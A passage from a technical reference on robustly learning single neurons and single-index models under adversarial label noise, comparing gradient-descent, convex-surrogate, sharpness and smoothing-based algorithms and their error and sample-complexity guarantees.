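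The ReLU algorithm needs no penalty, but it needs an upper bound W on the length of w*. It starts at 0 and clips labels whose absolute value exceeds a threshold of order W·log(W/opt). Without clipping, one very large label could dominate an average over a finite sample. Clipping has little effect on correct labels because well-behaved inputs have exponential tails, so w*·x rarely exceeds the threshold.

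The proof for ReLUs uses a small constant step size, although the theorem as printed makes it proportional to opt. The stated number of iterations is logarithmic in 1/opt, which requires the larger step so that each iteration shrinks the distance to w* by a constant factor until the noise dominates.

The sigmoid algorithm uses about d/opt examples, up to logarithmic factors. If opt is below the allowed extra error ε, then ε replaces it in these counts. When w is close to its maximum useful length of 1/opt, the sigmoid has a noticeable slope on only about an opt fraction of the inputs, so it takes d/opt examples to get d informative ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this count is optimal up to logarithmic factors. A steep sigmoid is almost a halfspace, and learning a halfspace to error ε takes on the order of d/ε examples even with clean labels.

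For ReLUs with bounded ‖w*‖, gradient descent needs only d·polylog(1/opt) examples. About half of the inputs activate the neuron however small opt is, and the random error that label noise causes in the averaged gradient shrinks with opt. The best previous constant-factor method for ReLUs needed at least on the order of d/ε examples. For d = 100 and ε = 0.0001, d/ε is a million, although the omitted constants and logarithms could change the comparison at any particular size.

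The paper reports no experiments, and its figures are only illustrations.

### What the earlier analysis had shown

Frei and colleagues had already split the gradient in the same way in 2020. They studied gradient descent on the unpenalized squared loss, starting at 0, with inputs of norm at most B and a target w* of length at most 1. The table compares their guarantees with those of the 2022 paper, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the sample counts.

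| Analysis | Activation | Inputs | Error, up to + ε | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Strictly increasing | Bounded | O(opt), with a factor that depends on B | 1/ε² |
| Frei and colleagues | ReLU | Bounded, with density near the origin | O(√opt) | 1/ε⁴ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Sigmoid | Well-behaved | O(opt) | d/ε |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | ReLU, bounded ‖w*‖ | Well-behaved | O(opt) | d |

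For strictly increasing activations, including sigmoids, the 2020 theorem requires only that the inputs be bounded. Its factor is 12(s/γ)³ + 2, where s is the activation's largest slope and γ is its smallest slope between −2B and 2B. For the logistic sigmoid with B = 1, this is about 164. But an input with 100 coordinates of variance 1 typically has norm about 10, and with B = 10 the factor is about 2 × 10²⁵ (this reference's calculations). Frei and colleagues point out that γ can be exponentially small in B, in which case it is preferable for B not to grow with the dimension. Because the factor can grow with the dimension through B, their theorem does not contradict the hardness result for arbitrary inputs, which rules out a factor that stays constant as the dimension grows.

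ReLUs have zero slope on half the line, so γ would be 0 and the theorem for strictly increasing activations does not apply. Some condition on the inputs is essential, because Frei and colleagues cite a construction by Yehudai and Shamir in which gradient descent from a random start fails with high probability even with clean labels. They therefore assume a minimum density near the origin, much like the condition for well-behaved distributions, and prove a loss of O(√opt). When opt is 0.0001, √opt is 0.01, which is 100 times larger.

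The 2022 paper describes this earlier ReLU bound as order d·opt, but the 2020 paper's theorem states it as O(√opt), with a constant that grows with B. The square root arises because the 2020 proof bounds the noise part using only the fact that ‖w − w*‖ is at most 1. It then compares a clean part of the same order as the loss with a noise part of order √opt. Diakonikolas and colleagues keep the factor ‖w − w*‖ in the noise part, so that part shrinks as w approaches w*, and the bound improves to O(opt). Frei and colleagues had been unsure whether the square root was "an artifact of our analysis" or an unavoidable result of non-convexity, and the improved bound shows that it was an artifact for well-behaved inputs and bounded ‖w*‖.

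## Convex surrogate losses and unknown activations

The convex surrogate is a loss whose gradient lacks σ′(w·x), the factor that makes the squared loss insensitive to errors on flat parts of the activation. For each example it integrates the error σ(r) − y as r runs from 0 to w·x:

G(w) = average of ∫₀^(w·x) (σ(r) − y) dr.

Differentiating with respect to the upper limit gives σ(w·x) − y, and the chain rule multiplies this by x, so the gradient of G is the average of (σ(w·x) − y)·x. The second derivative in a direction u is the average of σ′(w·x)·(u·x)², which is never negative if σ never decreases, so G is convex.

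For a ReLU, G is the average of max(0, w·x)²/2 − y·(w·x). For the logistic sigmoid with labels between 0 and 1, G is the logistic regression loss, up to a constant. No convex loss guarantees error O(opt) for halfspaces, and a steep sigmoid is almost a halfspace, so the positive results for G are for activations that keep rising, like the ReLU.

The surrogate G removes the bad local minimum that forces gradient descent on F to start at zero. At that minimum, which is −2√opt·w* in the example, the gradient of G is −w*/2, so a descent step moves straight toward w*. Starting at zero is also simpler with G, because its gradient there does not depend on the value chosen for the ReLU's derivative at 0.

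### From the surrogate to the squared loss

A minimizer of G need not minimize F, so a proof has to relate the two. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, related them using the Chow parameters of a neuron, which are the average of σ(w·x)·x. At a minimizer of G the gradient is zero, so the neuron's Chow parameters equal the average of y·x. The Chow parameters of w* are close to the same average, because label noise can shift it by at most √(2·opt), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

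It remains to show that two ReLUs with similar Chow parameters have similar weights. This follows from strong convexity, which means that for some constant μ > 0 and every pair u and v,

(∇G(u) − ∇G(v))·(u − v) ≥ μ‖u − v‖².

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved this inequality for ReLUs when the inputs are log-concave with mean zero and identity covariance. The minimizer of G is then within √(2·opt)/μ of w*, and its squared loss is O(opt).

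For Gaussian inputs, the argument gives an explicit constant (calculated for this reference). The Chow parameters of a ReLU are then w/2, so the minimizer of G is twice the average of y·x. It lies within 2√(2·opt) of w*, and its outputs differ from those of w* by at most 2√opt in root mean square. Its loss is at most (3 + 2√2)·opt, about 5.8·opt. These bounds hold at every noise level. In the trap example, the minimizer is (1 − 2√opt)·w*, with a loss of 2·opt.

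This was the first polynomial-time O(opt) + ε guarantee for ReLUs. The best earlier result for log-concave inputs was O(opt^(2/3)) + ε, which is ten times larger when opt is 0.001, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes bounded labels and uses d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ‖w*‖. The 2022 paper on gradient descent gives the requirement only as d/ε or more. Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave an improper learner that reaches (1 + η)·opt + ε for any constant η > 0 under subgaussian inputs. Its running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, but the exponent on d is about 1/η³.

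### Sharpness and weaker assumptions on the inputs

Strong convexity is more than the argument needs, because the learner only has to approach w*. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, replaced it with a condition that fixes one of the two points. In their usage, G is sharp if

∇G(w)·(w − w*) ≥ μ‖w − w*‖².

For example, the function equal to z² for positive z and 0 elsewhere is not strongly convex, because half of it is flat, but it still grows quadratically with distance from its set of minimizers. With noisy labels, Wang and colleagues prove the inequality for vectors of length up to 2‖w*‖, except those within O(√opt) of w*. The inequality isn't needed for those vectors because they already have loss O(opt).

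Their main assumption concerns only the inputs on the positive side of w*. For some constants γ and λ, the inputs with w*·x ≥ γ‖w*‖ must satisfy

average of (u·x)²·1{w*·x ≥ γ‖w*‖} ≥ λ for every unit vector u,

where 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If w·x is also positive, the example contributes as much to the clean part of the gradient as it does with the squared loss. If w·x is negative, the outputs of the two ReLUs still differ by at least γ‖w*‖. This is enough unless w·x is extremely negative, and a condition on the tails makes such inputs rare.

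The assumption does not require any density near the origin, so some discrete distributions satisfy it, including independent coordinates that are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Coordinates that are only ±1 can violate it. If w* points along (1, 1, 0, …, 0), every input on its positive side has x₁ = x₂, so these inputs do not vary along (1, −1, 0, …, 0).

The tails may also be much heavier than exponential. If the probability that |u·x| exceeds r falls like r^(−k) with k > 4, the algorithm needs about d·(1/ε)^(2/(k−4)) examples, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, this is 10,000d for k = 5, 100d for k = 6 and 10d for k = 8, ignoring constants. With exponential tails, d·polylog(1/ε) examples are enough, compared with d/ε² in 2020. The algorithm is still simple. It clips large labels, starts at w = 0 and takes gradient steps on G, averaging each over a fresh batch.

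The more general argument gives a larger approximation factor, of order B⁴/(λ⁴γ²) for a ReLU when the tails are bounded by B·r^(−5). For Gaussian inputs and the best choice of γ, this is about 2,000 before the theorem's unspecified constants (this reference's calculation), compared with 5.8 from the direct argument.

Sharpness has also allowed learning under changes in the data distribution. In *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise*, Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) let an adversary reweight the examples as well as corrupt the labels, with a penalty on large changes in the weights. They obtained a constant-factor approximation on the worst-case distribution from about d/ε² examples. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied data from several known groups whose proportions may shift. With about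 d/ε² examples per group, the learner's loss under the mixture that is worst for w* is at most a constant times the loss of w* on its worst single group, plus ε.

### Activations that are nearly flat or very steep

The sharpness theorem requires the activation to have slope at most b everywhere and at least a > 0 for positive inputs. The approximation factor grows polynomially in b/a, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an activation that levels off. With clean labels or zero-mean noise, the 2011 GLMtron algorithm of Kakade and colleagues works for every monotone activation of bounded slope, using the same gradient steps on G. Whether a constant factor was possible for this whole class under adversarial noise remained open until 2025, even with Gaussian inputs.

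Zarifis, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation*, began by working out when the usual gradients fail. Suppose w and w* have length 1 and meet at an angle θ. The gradients of F and G both average (σ(w·x) − y)·q(w·x)·x, with a weight q that equals σ′ for F and 1 for G. For Gaussian inputs, the pull of a descent step toward w* is at least

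sin²θ · average of σ′(w*·x)·q(w·x) − sin θ · √(2·opt) · ‖q‖,

where ‖q‖ is the root mean square of q(w·x). At any given w, the adversary can choose labels that make this an equality. If the second term is larger, the step turns w away from w*.

The best weight q depends on θ. Among inputs with w·x = s, the value of w*·x is Gaussian with mean s·cos θ and standard deviation sin θ. The average clean label on this slice is therefore σ averaged over that Gaussian, which is a smoothed version of σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weight that gives the strongest pull relative to the noise is the slope of this smoothed activation.

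The table gives the worst case for each weight when the activation rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.0001 around zero and opt = 0.0001. The calculations are this reference's own.

| Weight q | Steps are sure to improve the angle | Loss at the angle where that stops |
|---|---|---|
| σ′ (squared loss) | At no angle | No useful bound |
| 1 (surrogate) | Above about 2 degrees | About 50·opt |
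| Slope of the smoothed activation | Above about 0.1 degrees | At most about 7·opt |

Setting q = σ′ puts all the weight on a thin strip around the boundary of w, where the adversary can concentrate the noise. Setting q = 1 spreads the weight over all inputs, although clean labels give information about the angle only near the boundary. Smoothing matches the width of the strip to the current angle. The halfspace loss with its smoothed step works for the same reason, but its width stays fixed at a multiple of opt.

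The algorithm smooths the activation by keeping the labels and replacing each input x with ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is a fresh Gaussian noise vector. Here ρ should be close to cos θ, but θ is unknown, so the algorithm raises ρ gradually as the angle shrinks. It also needs a starting vector whose angle is of order 1/√log(1/ε) or less, which a random vector almost never has in high dimensions. It finds one by replacing each label y with 1 if y is above a chosen cutoff and 0 otherwise, then running a learner for halfspaces with adversarial noise.

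The method achieves error C·opt + ε for any known monotone activation with slope at most b. It uses about d(bW)²/ε + d/ε² examples, where W bounds ‖w*‖, and C depends on neither b nor W. The method also covers discontinuous activations such as steps, if the average of |σ(z)|^(2+ζ) over a Gaussian z is bounded for some ζ > 0. Zarifis and colleagues prove that monotonicity alone is not enough, even with clean labels.

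### When the activation is unknown

In a single-index model, the learner must find σ as well as w. If its guess for σ is wrong, a gradient step on the surrogate can move w in the wrong direction even without noise. In *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness*, Zarifis, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the true activation is a·t, the learner's guess is b·t with b > 2a, and w = w*/2. The predictions are too large, so the gradient step shortens w, although w is already too short.

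Their algorithm avoids such pairs by refitting the activation at every step. Once w is fixed, finding the best monotone function of w·x is a one-dimensional convex problem. The algorithm alternates between this fit and a surrogate gradient step that changes only the direction of w, and it tries a grid of possible lengths for w. This gave the first constant-factor guarantee for unknown activations, but it again requires the activation's slope to stay between a and b for positive inputs.

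Refitting does not combine easily with smoothing. The update needs the slope of the smoothed activation, and a fitted function can be close to σ while its slope is not. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, therefore estimate the direction of the update without estimating σ. Let v be the unit vector perpendicular to w that points toward w*. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

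1. It divides the inputs into thin slices according to w·x and computes in each slice the average of y·x⊥, where x⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to w.
2. It multiplies each slice's average vector by its own transpose and averages the resulting matrices over the slices, weighted by their probability.
3. It takes the top eigenvector of this matrix as an estimate of v or −v, and moves w a small step in one of these two directions, chosen at random.

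The eigenvector is informative because clean labels depend on x⊥ only through v·x. With clean labels and very thin slices, the matrix's value along v is sin²θ times the mean square of the smoothed slope, and its value in every direction orthogonal to v is zero. The smoothed gradient uses the same signal when σ is known. Noise adds at most order opt in the orthogonal directions, so v dominates until the loss is O(opt).

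An eigenvector is determined only up to sign, so the algorithm guesses the sign at each step. It takes only logarithmically many steps, so the probability that every guess is right is at least one over a polynomial. Repeating the procedure polynomially many times makes at least one successful run likely. Finally, the algorithm fits a monotone activation to each candidate w and keeps the best pair.

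The table compares the guarantees for unknown monotone activations. The 2023 result is by Gollakota and colleagues, who assumed labels between 0 and 1.

| Result | Activation | Inputs | Error, up to + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gollakota and colleagues, 2023 | Slope at most 1 | Bounded second moments | O(W√opt) |
| Zarifis and colleagues, 2024 | Slope at most b, and at least a for positive inputs | Well-behaved | O(opt), with a factor polynomial in b/a |
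| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Slope at most L | Gaussian | C·opt, with C universal |

The 2025 theorem is the only one of these with a constant that does not depend on the activation or on W, but it has the strongest assumption on the inputs. It also needs d²·poly(1/ε, W, L) examples, while the 2024 algorithm needs d/ε² times a polynomial in W.

Some non-monotone activations are also learnable if the learner knows them. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Robust Learning of Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm with error O(opt) + ε from about d^⌈k*/2⌉ + d/ε examples. The information exponent k* is the lowest positive degree at which σ has a nonzero coefficient when expanded in Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials of the Gaussian. This exponent is 1 for a ReLU and 2 for t².

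### Neurons with a threshold

A neuron with a threshold t, also called a bias, computes σ(w·x − t). Shifting the activation by t removes the threshold, so the 2025 theorems apply. If σ is known, the learner can search over t. If σ is unknown, t is part of the unknown activation.

A high threshold makes informative examples rare. With Gaussian inputs, ‖w*‖ = 1 and threshold t = 3, only 0.135% of inputs activate a ReLU. Learning an arbitrary ReLU from random examples takes on the order of d/ε labels even without noise. In their 2026 paper on ReLUs with queries, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that a learner that can query the label of any point needs only d·polylog(1/ε) + min(1/p, 1/ε) labels, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the share of inputs that activate the best ReLU. Finding one active input takes about 1/p queries, and the learner can then search nearby for more. For t = 3 and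 d = 100, 1/p is about 740, whereas collecting 100 active inputs at random takes about 74,000 examples.

These results rely on Gaussian inputs, whose components in perpendicular directions are independent. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues still described it as an open problem to get a constant-factor approximation for halfspaces or ReLUs with a threshold under broader input distributions, even when the activation is known.

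Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners*, nearly settled the halfspace case for log-concave inputs. One version of their algorithm runs in polynomial time and has error at most opt times a power of log(1/opt), plus ε. The best earlier polynomial-time guarantee was of order √opt. Another version reaches error C·opt + ε, but its running time, poly(d)·2^polylog(1/ε), grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε. Both versions combine many weak predictors fitted on separate regions, so the output need not be a halfspace. The method applies to functions with finitely many output values, so the problem remains open for ReLUs with a threshold.
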